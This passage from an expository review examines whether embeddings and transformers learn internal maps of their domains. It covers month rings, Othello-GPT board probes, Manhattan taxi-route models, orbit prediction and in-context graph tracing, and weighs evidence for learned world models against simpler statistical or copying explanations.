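The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, so with thousands of such words, 144 missing entries hardly change the leading eigenvectors. Compressing the embeddings into fewer dimensions than there are words keeps the pattern that most of the vocabulary shares, which fills in the missing relations between months. Without this compression, the embeddings could reproduce the zeros exactly, and the ring would disappear. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

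In *Reconstructing Maps from Text*, however, Jones and colleagues controlled which words occurred together and found that, for places, traditional word-embedding methods needed direct co-occurrence to reproduce a map. Both results could be right if the controlled text had too few other words linked to the same locations.

Filling in deleted relations meets part of the definition of a cognitive map, but the embeddings encode only how strongly items are associated. Deriving a route or a date from their layout requires a separate mechanism.

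### From word embeddings to language models

Large language models predict the next token from a whole passage, so a theory about pairs of words may not apply to them. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) partly addresses this gap. It uses a table with a row for each word and a column for each context, which records whether the word ever follows that context in the training text. In its analysis, next-token training produces word and context vectors that factor a centred version of this table into its main components, with the largest learned first. In a small example with sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is…", the first component separated plants from animals, and the second separated mammals from other animals. However, the analysis assumes that training can adjust each context's vector freely, so it does not describe how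 a transformer computes that vector from the words.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found similar effects in networks that compress lists of the words in internet texts. Correlations between words produced clusters of related meanings and circular structures like those in real language models.

The more direct evidence comes from language models themselves. In Gemma 2 2B, Karkada and colleagues found the predicted ring for months and curve for years. To estimate how much of Llama-2-7B's decodable geography overlaps with static embeddings, Barenholtz removed everything in the model's hidden states that a linear map could predict from those embeddings. This removed at most a third of the variance, but R² for coordinates fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39. Removing the same amount of variance in random directions made almost no difference.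 Most of the information the probe used was therefore of a kind that word associations also provide.

### Statistics or the world?

One interpretation is that the geometry only summarizes word use. Barenholtz looked for words whose similarity to place names varied with the places' coordinates. Names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of western places were closer to "ucla" and "purdue", both American universities. Names of southern places were closer to words such as "dengue". Together, these associations let a probe estimate a place's coordinates, even though none of the words is a coordinate. A system could learn these associations without representing the Earth's surface as a surface.

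The other interpretation is that the model has recovered a latent variable of the world from these statistics. "Ski" and "December" occur together because winter affects both what people do and what they write. Compressing thousands of such associations into one ring recovers their common cause, or at least something that varies with it. Astronomers also use correlations in their data to infer things they cannot observe directly, so a representation learned from statistics can still be a representation of the world.

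For static embeddings, the first interpretation is more accurate in one respect. Where the text and the world differ, the embeddings follow the text, as the kinks at the world wars show. The newspaper maps had similar distortions, with each paper doing worse in its own part of the country. The *Los Angeles Times* produced larger errors than the two New York papers for cities in the West, and smaller ones for cities in the Midwest and Northeast. These methods recover positions in how people write about places and times, which usually resemble the actual positions in space or time.

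A language model could do more than count words, since it can combine statements. The match between its geometry and the world cannot show whether it does, because the theory predicts much the same match from co-occurrence alone. Tests need cases like those Barenholtz proposes, where a described location conflicts with the usual associations of a name. Even if the geometry began as a by-product of word statistics, the model can still use it. Karkada and colleagues point to other studies in which language models used circular representations to answer questions such as which month comes five months after November.

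The main thing the theory leaves out is how models use context. Static embeddings give "May" one vector that mixes the month with the verb, which pulls it out of the ring of months. Gemma showed the same distortion in every layer when it received the word alone. When the prompt was "The month of the year is May", the distortion faded over successive layers as the model resolved the word's meaning. Karkada and colleagues have no theory of that process. Word counts from the training text also cannot explain a layout that a model forms from a walk in its prompt, where the places have arbitrary names and new links.

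## Do models trained on game moves or taxi routes learn the system behind them?

Transformers trained only on lists of game moves or taxi directions learn much of the board or street map behind them, and they use it to choose legal moves. But some treat the same position differently depending on the moves or turns that led to it, and many of their routes fail after a single detour. Researchers know every state and rule of these systems, so they can check a model's internal states and predictions against the truth at every step.

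### A board inside an Othello model

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. Each disc a player places must trap a line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Four discs fill the centre at the start, so a game can be written as a list of at most 60 moves, such as D6 or C5. Whether a move is legal depends on the colours of the discs on the board, which the list does not include.

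Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in such lists, without telling it anything about the board or the rules. One version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. Another was trained on about 112,000 tournament games, and its error rate was 5.17%. To test whether the model had memorised games, the researchers removed every game that began with C5, one of the four possible openings, and trained it again. The error rate was still 0.02%.

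They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the 27% they got wrong on an untrained model. Probes with an extra nonlinear layer got 1.7% wrong on the model trained on random games, compared with about 26% on an untrained one.

To test whether the model used this board, Li and colleagues edited it. For example, to change a white disc on E6 to black, they adjusted the hidden state at the latest move in small steps until the probe classified E6 as black. If the model uses the board to predict moves, its predictions should then match the legal moves on the edited board. They repeated the edit in every layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers could otherwise restore the original disc from information about earlier moves.

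If the edited board had ten legal moves, they took the model's ten most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. The edit reduced the average number of errors per case from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game could produce, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model had never seen a game that led to such a board, so it could not have been recalling one.

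### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes failed because they used the wrong labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"). A linear probe then classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% when the labels were black and white. Always guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game would be right 61.8% of the time.

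The rules are the same for both players, so the model only needs to know whose disc is whose. Let m be 1 for one of my discs and −1 for one of yours, and let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The colour of a disc, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

colour = m × t.

A linear probe can add m and t with any weights, but it cannot multiply them. It can still tell an empty square from an occupied one, which helps explain why it did better than guessing. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that the new labels worked even for a single-layer Othello model.

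Nanda and colleagues could now edit the model's representation of the board by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the hidden state in each layer, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Erasing a disc with the "empty" direction reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

The model may not rely only on its internal board to find legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so the model could often find them with a simpler rule. But it still used the board in late positions, because editing the board there changed the predicted moves as expected.

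### Shared representations and local rules

Other architectures also learn to play legally. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven models, including T5, Llama 2 and Mistral. After training on the full set of random games, each model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to 2.8–6.2%.

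Yuan and Søgaard also fitted linear maps between the hidden states of different models. After this alignment, the average cosine similarity between pairs ranged from 69% to 97%. They consider this stronger evidence of a learned board than the earlier probes, but they compared the models with one another, not with a board. All the models read the same moves, so their hidden states could match without representing the discs. These models had seen only 20,000 games. On random games, their top predictions were illegal 27% to 38% of the time, yet their similarities were still 73% to 97%. High similarity therefore does not show that both models have learned the board accurately.

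Researchers also disagree about how Othello-GPT works out the state of the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) argues that the model combines many rules that each cover a small part of the board. One rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's if someone has played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. The rule is wrong when B4 or C4 belongs to the player about to move, and later layers have to correct the error.

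The researchers found similar local detectors for legal moves. In Othello, 1,036 different lines of discs can make a move legal. Individual neurons in three of the later layers detected groups of these lines almost perfectly, and together these neurons covered 75% of the lines. Switching off such a neuron in the middle layers usually made the matching move slightly less likely, but switching one off in the last layer made the move more likely, because those neurons suppress moves.

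These rules are consistent with the evidence for an internal board, since the model could use them to compute the board. The researchers could not rule out that the model also learned a single compact algorithm. Readers of their post replied that many local checks running in parallel may be close to the best a transformer can do. Working out the board move by move can take 60 steps, but the model has eight layers and cannot feed a finished board from one move back into the early layers at the next.

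### Two tests of coherence

Predicting legal moves is weak evidence that a model has learned the system behind them. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs deep. A model that ignored the board and picked columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

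Their two tests check more than the next move. Suppose a street has five junctions, numbered 1 to 5 from west to east, and a car starts at junction 2. Driving east and then west brings it back to junction 2, as does driving west and then east. A model should permit exactly the same continuations after either route, and the compression test checks whether it does.

The distinction test uses routes that end in different places. The car can go east or west from both junction 2 and junction 3, so the possible next moves don't distinguish them. But "east, east, east" is possible from junction 2 and runs off the street from junction 3. A model that tracks the car's position should accept this continuation after a route to junction 2 and reject it after a route to junction 3.

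Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as permitted if the model gives every move in it a probability above 1%. For distinction, they consider the shortest continuations that separate two states. Recall is the share of the true separating continuations that the model gets right, and precision is the share of the model's own separating continuations that actually separate the states. For compression, they sample 30 continuations after one of two routes and check that the model permits them all after the other. The pair fails if there is a single mismatch. If each continuation had an independent 2% chance of a mismatch, about 45% of pairs would fail, so a low score does not mean that the model treats the two routes as leading to entirely different places.

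### Taxi rides through Manhattan

They applied these tests to transformers trained on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route gives its start and destination, followed by compass directions such as "north" or "southwest". One model learned from the shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides. Another learned from routes computed after the researchers varied the street lengths to imitate traffic, which produced several "shortest" routes for the same ride. The third learned from random walks.

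All three models nearly always chose a legal next turn, and a linear probe could usually read the current intersection from their hidden states. The first model found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places, but its other scores were much worse. The last two columns of the table show how often each model's routes were valid when the researchers replaced some of its turns with random legal ones that kept the destination reachable.

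| Training routes | Intersection decoded | Compression | Distinction (precision / recall) | Valid routes, 1% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 / 0.20 | 69% | 0% |
| Shortest, with varied traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 / 0.24 | 52% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 99% | 74% |

When the researchers replaced 10% of turns, the first two models produced valid routes only 8% and 3% of the time, while the random-walk model still produced valid routes every time. Its rate fell to 51% when they replaced 75% of its turns with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability.

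The scores depend partly on the 1% threshold. Lowering it to 0.01% raised the random-walk model's compression score to 0.79, while both of its distinction scores stayed at 0.97 or higher. At 0.0001%, compression reached 0.99, but distinction recall fell to 0.11 because almost the same continuations passed the threshold everywhere. The other two models' distinction scores stayed below 0.5 at every threshold the researchers tried.

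Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map implied by each model's routes. They kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a route could not otherwise continue. Even the random-walk model's map had streets labelled "northwest" that headed east, and others that would have needed flyovers. To test whether random errors could explain this, the researchers added them to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not just random.

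The type of route may explain the differences between the models. Shortest routes rarely show a car taking a wrong turn and recovering, while random walks reach the same intersection in many ways. But the random-walk model was also trained on 91 million routes, compared with 2.9 million for the shortest-route model, and was about 17 times as large. The traffic model was as large as the random-walk model and still did badly, so size alone cannot explain the gap.

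Othello showed the same pattern. The model trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction measures. The model trained on tournament games scored 0.00 on compression, and only 5% of its games stayed legal when random moves replaced 10% of its own. Yet Li and colleagues' best probe had misclassified only 9.4% of its squares. That is about six squares on a board of 64, enough to change which moves are legal. A probe can therefore score well even when the model rarely has the whole board right.

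General language models can have the same weakness. GPT-4 solved every three-person seating puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers for each set about which further clues could be true, and its compression score was 0.21.

### A faithful map with unreliable navigation

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's hidden states and reached a more favourable conclusion. They found a direction for each intersection, and for 99.6% of intersections this direction could identify the taxi's location with at least 90% accuracy on new data.

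They then shifted the taxi's encoded position to an intersection next to the destination. If the model used this position, its next move should take the taxi from there to the destination. This worked at least once for 99.3% of the intersections they could test, which is a lenient standard. To test for streets, they inserted an intersection's direction, gave the model a legal move and checked which intersection's direction grew most. The correct intersection's direction grew most for 76.6% of streets and was among the top five for 93.3%.

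The model also encodes the compass bearing of its destination. When Beckmann and colleagues removed this signal, the model still made legal turns but could rarely reach distant destinations, so its ability to follow the streets is separate from its ability to head in the right direction.

Beckmann and colleagues trace the taxi model's errors to overlap between intersections. A hidden state has only 1,600 numbers, so thousands of intersections cannot all have perpendicular directions. The average angle between an intersection's direction and that of its nearest neighbour in this space is 48 degrees, so moving a hidden state towards one also moves it about two-thirds as far towards the other. The correct signal is usually strong enough to outweigh this overlap, but it weakens when the taxi has already made many moves and is still far from its destination, a situation that almost never arose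 in training.

The researchers recreated this situation by asking for routes between places that were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. The taxi's location could still be decoded 99% of the time, but 8.5% of routes contained an illegal move. These figures are compatible because even rare errors add up over a long route. A model that makes one mistake in every thousand moves will make at least one on about 9% of 99-move routes. Strengthening the signal for the correct intersection, or removing the interference, made illegal moves much less likely, which supports the explanation.

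They also challenge the compression test. In 146 pairs of routes to the same place, the model's hidden states identified the correct intersection every time, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. When the researchers moved the destination further away without changing the routes already taken, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The model's errors came after the end of these routes, as the continuations became longer and less familiar.

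This reply shows that a model with a good map can still produce bad routes, and that reconstructing a map from those routes cannot distinguish a faulty map from faulty navigation. It does not show that the random-walk model navigates reliably. It also covers only that model, so it does not show that the two models trained on shorter routes have faithful maps.

A different training method can also help. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training models to predict several future turns at once improved compression on the taxi routes. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used 48 layers even for a small model of these routes, because deeper transformers track a changing state better.

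### Does the model generalise by state?

A model might represent its position without relying on that representation when learning something new. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the inductive bias probe to test for this. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when several fit the data.

On the street with five junctions, the researcher gives each junction a random label of 0 or 1. The model then receives a little further training, called fine-tuning, on a few routes with the label of the junction where each one ends. If it generalises by location, it should give the same label to any two new routes that end at the same junction. The researcher repeats this with many random labellings and calculates two quantities:

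R = P(same prediction | same state)

D = 1 − P(same prediction | different states).

A model that always predicted 1 would have a perfect R but a D of zero. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 0 means the predictions carry no information about the state and 1 is perfect. On a street like this one, a transformer scored 0.48 for R and 0.68 for D, although its top predictions were always legal. An LSTM, an older kind of network that updates a memory with each token, scored higher, with 0.78 for R and 0.92 for D.

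On Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62. A transformer with no previous training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84 after the same fine-tuning, so learning the game had not made the model more likely to generalise by board. The test was narrow because all the inputs came from orderings of the same ten opening moves.

Othello training did help with more natural tasks. The trained transformer was right 96% of the time at identifying whether black or white had more discs, compared with 75% for the one that started from scratch. So the model had learned something reusable about the board, even though it did not generalise random labels by board.

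The difference may arise because the hidden states can record the order of the moves as well as the board. Nanda and colleagues trained their linear probe on enough games for it to learn which directions to ignore. A model fine-tuned on only 100 labelled examples can instead come to rely on the order of the moves, and may then label the same board differently depending on how it was reached. A probe can therefore read the board accurately from a model that does not use the board by default when it learns a new task.

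The models also tended to group boards that allowed the same next moves. The transformer's D score was 0.46 for different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned models to predict the whole board, even the incorrect predictions often had the right legal moves. Distinguishing boards with the same legal moves does little to help a model predict the immediate next move.

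Beckmann and colleagues found similar groups in the taxi model, which represented intersections with the same legal turns by similar directions. They think this grouping is useful because if the model briefly confuses two such intersections, its next turn is still legal, and it can use its record of recent positions to recover.

### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on the simulated orbits of planets around stars. It predicted new positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. Kepler had also predicted orbits accurately, by describing them as ellipses, before Newton explained them through a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

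F ∝ m₁m₂ / r².

To see which description the model was closer to, the researchers fine-tuned it to predict this force. Its predictions for the solar system were poor. They then searched for a formula that fitted its predictions on each of five samples of other planetary systems and got a different one each time, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance. The same search found Newton's law in all five samples when applied to a simple predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities, so the data and the search method were adequate.

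Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace much of this failure to how the model received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. Neighbouring intervals started with unrelated vectors, so the model had to learn from the data that they were close together. It learned this only roughly. A linear probe on the token vectors had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit became four blurred clouds of points. A model with such a poor map of space can't accurately compute distances or a force that depends on them.

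In experiments with simple waves, Liu and colleagues found that the probe's error followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 D^(−1.15) V^(1.33),

where D is the amount of training data and V is the number of intervals. Doubling the number of intervals therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally accurate. Using the coordinates directly as numbers avoids the problem, but small prediction errors then build up along the orbit. Adding noise to the positions during training made the model more robust to them.

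The number of past positions the model was given also affected what it learned. With many, it fitted an ellipse and continued the curve, as Kepler would have done. When Liu and colleagues limited it to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of the gravitational force. Under Newton's law, the last two positions are enough to predict the next one if the time between them is short, so computing the force is more useful for a model with so little history.

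## Can a model form a map from a walk given in its prompt?

When a language model reads a long enough walk through a grid or ring of words that the prompt does not describe, its hidden states for those words take on the same layout. Researchers place the words at random, so the layout cannot come from word statistics in the training text. But a model can predict a valid next word by recalling which words followed the current one earlier in the walk, and attention can produce the layout through a simple blending of hidden states, without using any information about the overall shape. Researchers disagree about how much more than this models do.

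### Graph tracing

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) introduced a task called graph tracing. They placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird", "sand" and "math", at random on a 4×4 grid and linked each word to the ones directly beside, above and below it. They took a random walk along the links and listed each word they reached. The model, usually Llama-3.1-8B, received only this list and had to predict the next word. They measured accuracy as the total probability the model gave to neighbours of the current word.

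They also used a ring of ten words and a hexagonal lattice of 30. For the ring, the prompt consisted of random pairs of neighbours instead of a continuous walk. Neuroscientists have found similar results in brain scans of people who saw pictures in an order set by a hidden graph.

Park and colleagues averaged each word's hidden states over the latest 50 tokens and plotted the top two principal components. With enough text, the plot showed the grid or ring. In the ring experiment, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer, as their ordinary meanings would suggest. By layer 26 of 32, they were on opposite sides of the ring, where the researchers had placed them. Smaller Llama and Gemma models gave similar results.

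Dirichlet energy, which is low when neighbouring nodes have similar hidden states, reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues took this as a sign that the model learns the structure first and then uses it to make predictions. They also proved that if hidden states minimise this energy without all becoming identical, PCA recovers the coordinates that mathematicians often use to draw a graph. The model's top two principal components had a cosine similarity of 0.93 to 0.95 with these coordinates for the grid and ring, and about 0.75 for the hexagonal lattice.

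To test whether the model was merely remembering earlier steps, they calculated how soon it could have done so. If each word in the prompt is a random choice from n words, the chance that a particular word has appeared among the first l is

P(seen) = 1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ.

For a grid of 25 words, this curve reaches 98% after 100 words. Llama's accuracy rose more slowly at first and then sped up, so neither this curve nor one that required two appearances fit. However, the mismatch only rules out perfect recall of a step after one or two appearances. Recall that improves gradually with repetition would also lag behind these curves. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) uses similar curves for newly trained models, but only to mark when copying becomes possible.

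In a preliminary intervention, Park and colleagues changed the current word's position along the top two components to match another word's. On the ring, the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 61% of the time, compared with 20% without the change and 17% with a random vector. Changing three components raised the figure to 77%. A flat ring has only two dimensions, so the components may also help to identify the word itself.

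### Scrambled weekdays

Park and colleagues also tried words that already had a layout. Language models represent the days of the week as a ring, so the researchers put the days on a new ring in a scrambled order. The top two components still showed the ordinary week, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth. But the model's predictions followed the ordinary week only at first. This tendency dropped quickly, and predictions that fitted the new ring gradually took over. A similarity score based on all the dimensions could therefore have missed the structure that best matched the model's answers.

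David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, got a different result when they stated the scrambled order as a rule instead of showing examples. They applied RSA to the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. In Gemma-31B, the average correlation was 0.87 with the stated order and −0.03 with the ordinary week. Of the 5,040 possible orders of the days, the stated one fitted best. But Qwen-9B kept the ordinary week, and Llama-3.1-8B, the model that Park and colleagues mainly used, did not form the new layout at all.

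Where in the text researchers measure hidden states may explain part of the disagreement. In Gemma-31B, the hidden state at the day's own token still reflected the ordinary week, while those towards the end of the sentence reflected the stated order instead. Park and colleagues had averaged the hidden states at the day tokens.

### Remembering what came next

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) offers a simpler explanation of graph tracing, based on two kinds of attention head. A previous-token head copies information about each word into the hidden state of the word after it. When "apple" comes up again, an induction head uses this information to find the words that followed "apple" earlier and raises their probability. If "bird" once followed "apple", the model can predict "bird". Every step in the walk goes to a neighbour, so every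 recalled word is a valid answer, and the model doesn't need to know that the words form a grid.

To identify such heads, Arditi gave Llama-3.1-8B random sequences of tokens that repeated once, scored each of the model's 1,024 heads on how closely its attention fitted each pattern, and switched off the top-scoring heads by setting their outputs to zero. Switching off the top four induction heads reduced accuracy on the grid from about 0.90 to 0.60, and switching off the top 32 reduced it to 0.40. Switching off two previous-token heads brought it below 0.60, and switching off 32 brought it to about 0.30. Switching off 32 random heads left it at about 0.85.

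When Arditi switched off 32 induction heads, accuracy fell by more than half, but the grid was still visible in the top two components. A visible grid is therefore not enough for good predictions. Switching off 32 previous-token heads lowered accuracy and also disrupted the grid.

Arditi suggests that the grid is a by-product of the previous-token heads. These heads blend each word's hidden state with that of the word before it, which in a walk is always a neighbour. Averaged over many visits, a word's hidden state then contains the word itself plus a mixture of its neighbours. Neighbouring words therefore have similar hidden states, because they share some components. In Llama, the hidden states for "math" tended to lie between the averages for "math" and "plane" when it followed "plane", and between those for "math" and "egg" when it followed "egg". Arditi also assigned 16 random vectors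 to the grid and added to each the average of its neighbours. After this single step, PCA showed a clear grid.

### Why blending neighbours produces a ring

A ring of ten words shows why this works. Suppose their vectors start out unrelated, with the same length and at right angles to one another, as random vectors with thousands of dimensions nearly are. Blending then gives word i the vector

e′ᵢ = eᵢ + ½(eᵢ₋₁ + eᵢ₊₁).

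Any pattern of values around the ring is a sum of waves and, as with the months of the year, combining neighbours on both sides only rescales each wave. Neighbouring words are 36 degrees apart, so blending multiplies a wave that goes through k cycles around the ring by

1 + cos(36° × k).

The smoothest wave, which rises and falls once around the ring, grows by a factor of 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. The most jagged wave alternates between high and low at every word, so it is multiplied by 1 − 1 = 0 and disappears. PCA removes the constant part that all the words share. The table shows how the remaining variance changes.

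| Cycles around the ring | Multiplied by | Share of variance before | Share of variance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.81 | 22.2% | 59.5% |
| 2 | 1.31 | 22.2% | 31.2% |
| 3 | 0.69 | 22.2% | 8.7% |
| 4 | 0.19 | 22.2% | 0.7% |
| 5 (alternating) | 0 | 11.1% | 0% |

The top two components are the cosine and sine versions of the smoothest wave, so the plot shows the words in the right order around a ring, even though the calculation only combined adjacent words.

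The same blending step would also produce a good RSA score. Before blending, the squared distance between any two words is 2. Afterwards it is 1 for neighbours, 2.5 for words two steps apart and 3 for all other pairs. These distances have a rank correlation of about 0.92 with the number of steps along the ring. The normalised Dirichlet energy falls from 0.22 to 0.09. So neither measure can show that a model has worked out the shape of the whole ring.

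In the plot, words on opposite sides of the ring are the furthest apart, but in the full space they are no further apart than words separated by three steps. A better test would compare only pairs at least three steps apart. If the distance between words still increased with the number of steps, one round of blending could not be the whole explanation.

Park and colleagues' ring prompts consisted of separate pairs, so only every second word was certain to follow one of its neighbours on the ring. This halves the useful blending, but the smoothest wave would still account for the most variance, at 44%.

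### Why the layout sharpens

Arditi acknowledges that one round of blending does not explain why the grid becomes clear only after hundreds of words. Previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt, so they do not explain the delay. Averaging over more visits cannot explain it either, because a 50-token window contains about three visits to each of the 16 words whether it comes early or late. Arditi's calculation also omits how real heads transform a vector before adding it elsewhere.

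Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025) developed a fuller theory in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*. They assume that a word attends to earlier occurrences of the same word, occurrences of its neighbours, all the words in general, or the first token of the prompt. These four patterns accounted for over 70% of the attention connections they examined in real models. Because the attention to neighbours covers the whole prompt, each word's hidden state approaches a fixed vector as the prompt gets longer. Its distance from that vector shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k, where k is the position in the prompt.

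Every layer then blends the words again. On the ring of ten words, a second round of blending would raise the smoothest wave's share of the variance from about 60% to 77%, so the theory predicts a clearer layout in deeper layers as well as in longer prompts. Dirichlet energy falls without reaching zero because blending removes the jagged patterns but preserves the smooth ones. The words' original meanings also fade, because placing the words randomly on the grid spreads those meanings across patterns that blending mostly removes.

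Yang and colleagues tested a further prediction by making 1% of the steps in a walk jump to a random word. As the prompt got longer, the model predicted fewer invalid steps and eventually none, even though the prompt still contained random jumps. This fits the theory, but a model that predicted the word that most often followed the current one would also learn to ignore rare jumps. The theory takes the attention patterns as given and explains the shape they produce, but it does not show whether later layers use that shape.

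### Does the layout affect the answers?

Two studies from 2026 looked for evidence that the layout contributes to the model's predictions. Ransome, in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, reproduced the grid in Llama-3.1-8B and found layouts for several other graphs, including one that seemed three-dimensional. When the same words moved to new places on the grid, the layout occupied almost entirely different directions in the hidden states. Ransome had not expected this, but it fits Arditi's account, in which a word's vector depends on its neighbours.

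Ransome then removed the three directions that best captured the grid across ten walks. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing three random directions left it at 89.7%. Switching off 32 of the heads that Arditi had linked to copying reduced accuracy to 28%, and removing the grid directions as well reduced it to 20%. That is almost no better than chance, which Ransome puts at 18.8%. The figure for a random guess among the 16 words is about 19.8%, because a walk visits the words with the most neighbours more often. Ransome concludes that the layout is a significant part of how the copying heads produce correct answers.

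The result shows that the model uses information in those directions, but that information need not be a map. The averages for 16 words differ along at most 15 directions, so removing three of the strongest also makes the words harder to tell apart. An induction head would then be less able to match an earlier "apple". Removing three random directions out of 4,096 hardly affects those differences, so it is a weak control. A stricter control would remove three of the other directions that separate the words. The same doubt applies to Park and colleagues' intervention, which may have made the model treat one word as another and retrieve what had followed that other word.

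Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B prompts that switched between walks on a grid and walks on a ring. In one version, both graphs used the same 16 words. When the two kinds of walk were equally common, both graphs were visible in separate directions of the hidden states. The researchers argue that copying local steps would produce a single blend of the two.

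But a single blend can contain both graphs. Suppose the seven weekdays form two rings, one linking each day to the next and the other linking days that are two apart. If the average of a day's four neighbours is added to each day's vector, the smoothest wave on the first ring is multiplied by 1.20, the smoothest wave on the second by 0.86, and the only other wave by 0.44. PCA would then show the first ring in the top two components and the second in the next two, much as Park and colleagues found with the scrambled week. Finding the two graphs in separate directions is therefore weak evidence against copying.

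Kowalyshyn and colleagues also found that the model needed more text to learn the grid when more of the prompt came from the ring. They interpret this as competition between two hypotheses about the structure, but a model that only copied would also need more text, because such a prompt contains fewer grid steps. Their normalised Dirichlet energy rose slightly, from 0.785 to 0.828, as the ring became clearer in the plots, although a closer match should have lowered it.

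Their interventions are more informative. In the first, they prepared 200 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt from the ring and one from the grid, both ending on the same word. They replaced the final hidden state of the ring prompt with that of the grid prompt and measured how far the model's preference moved from ring neighbours to grid neighbours. The shift was 60% of the full difference at layer 16 and 99% at layer 30. By the late layers, the replacement also increased the model's preference for grid links that had never appeared in the ring prompt.

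Only the ring prompt lacked these links. The grid prompt, which supplied the replacement, was 1,400 words long, and a walk of that length crosses each of the grid's 24 links about 58 times. The late hidden state could therefore have carried over an answer the model had already copied from the grid prompt.

In the second intervention, Kowalyshyn and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state for ring prompts from the average for grid prompts. Adding five times this difference to the final hidden state of new ring prompts moved the model's preference 45% of the way towards the grid. A random vector of the same length moved it by 2%, and one calculated from shuffled grid and ring labels had almost no effect. The same vector worked across many prompts and words, so its effect is harder to explain as the transfer of a single copied answer. This suggests the model has a general signal for which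 graph it is following.

That signal could still be simpler than a map. A grid walk visits each of the four central words twice as often as each corner, while a ring walk visits all the words equally often, so part of the vector's effect might be to make the central words more likely. The vector also had much less effect on links that were absent from the ring prompt. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model both copies local steps and represents the overall structure, and combines the two before making a prediction.

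### What each account explains

Copying explains why the model can answer correctly and why it does so much worse without a few particular heads. Blending explains the grid layout in the plots and the lower Dirichlet energy, and why the grid remains when the induction heads are turned off. Repeated blending explains why the layout sharpens in later layers. Together, copying and blending could explain why the layout forms before accuracy rises, since the layout needs only the previous-token heads, while correct answers also need the induction heads.

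The idea that the model infers the whole graph also fits most of these observations, but it doesn't explain why the grid can remain visible while accuracy collapses. Its best support is the vector that shifts predictions from the ring to the grid. A model that infers the whole graph should be able to use it for more than predicting the next word, but Lepori and colleagues found that models struggle to do so.

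### When remembering one step is not enough

A model can succeed at graph tracing by remembering single steps, so success is little evidence of what else it can infer. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) used sequences for which remembering single steps is not enough. As a simple example, suppose a prompt repeats the letters F, F, Q. An F can be followed by F or Q, so to predict the next letter the model has to know whether it has just read the first F or the second.

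Their sequences came from hidden Markov models, random processes that move between unseen states and produce a letter at each move. The best possible predictor keeps a probability for every unseen state, together called its belief state, and updates them after each letter:

b′ⱼ = Σᵢ bᵢTᵢⱼ(x) / Σᵢₖ bᵢTᵢₖ(x).

Here bᵢ is the current probability of state i, and Tᵢⱼ(x) is the probability that the process, when in state i, produces letter x and moves to state j.

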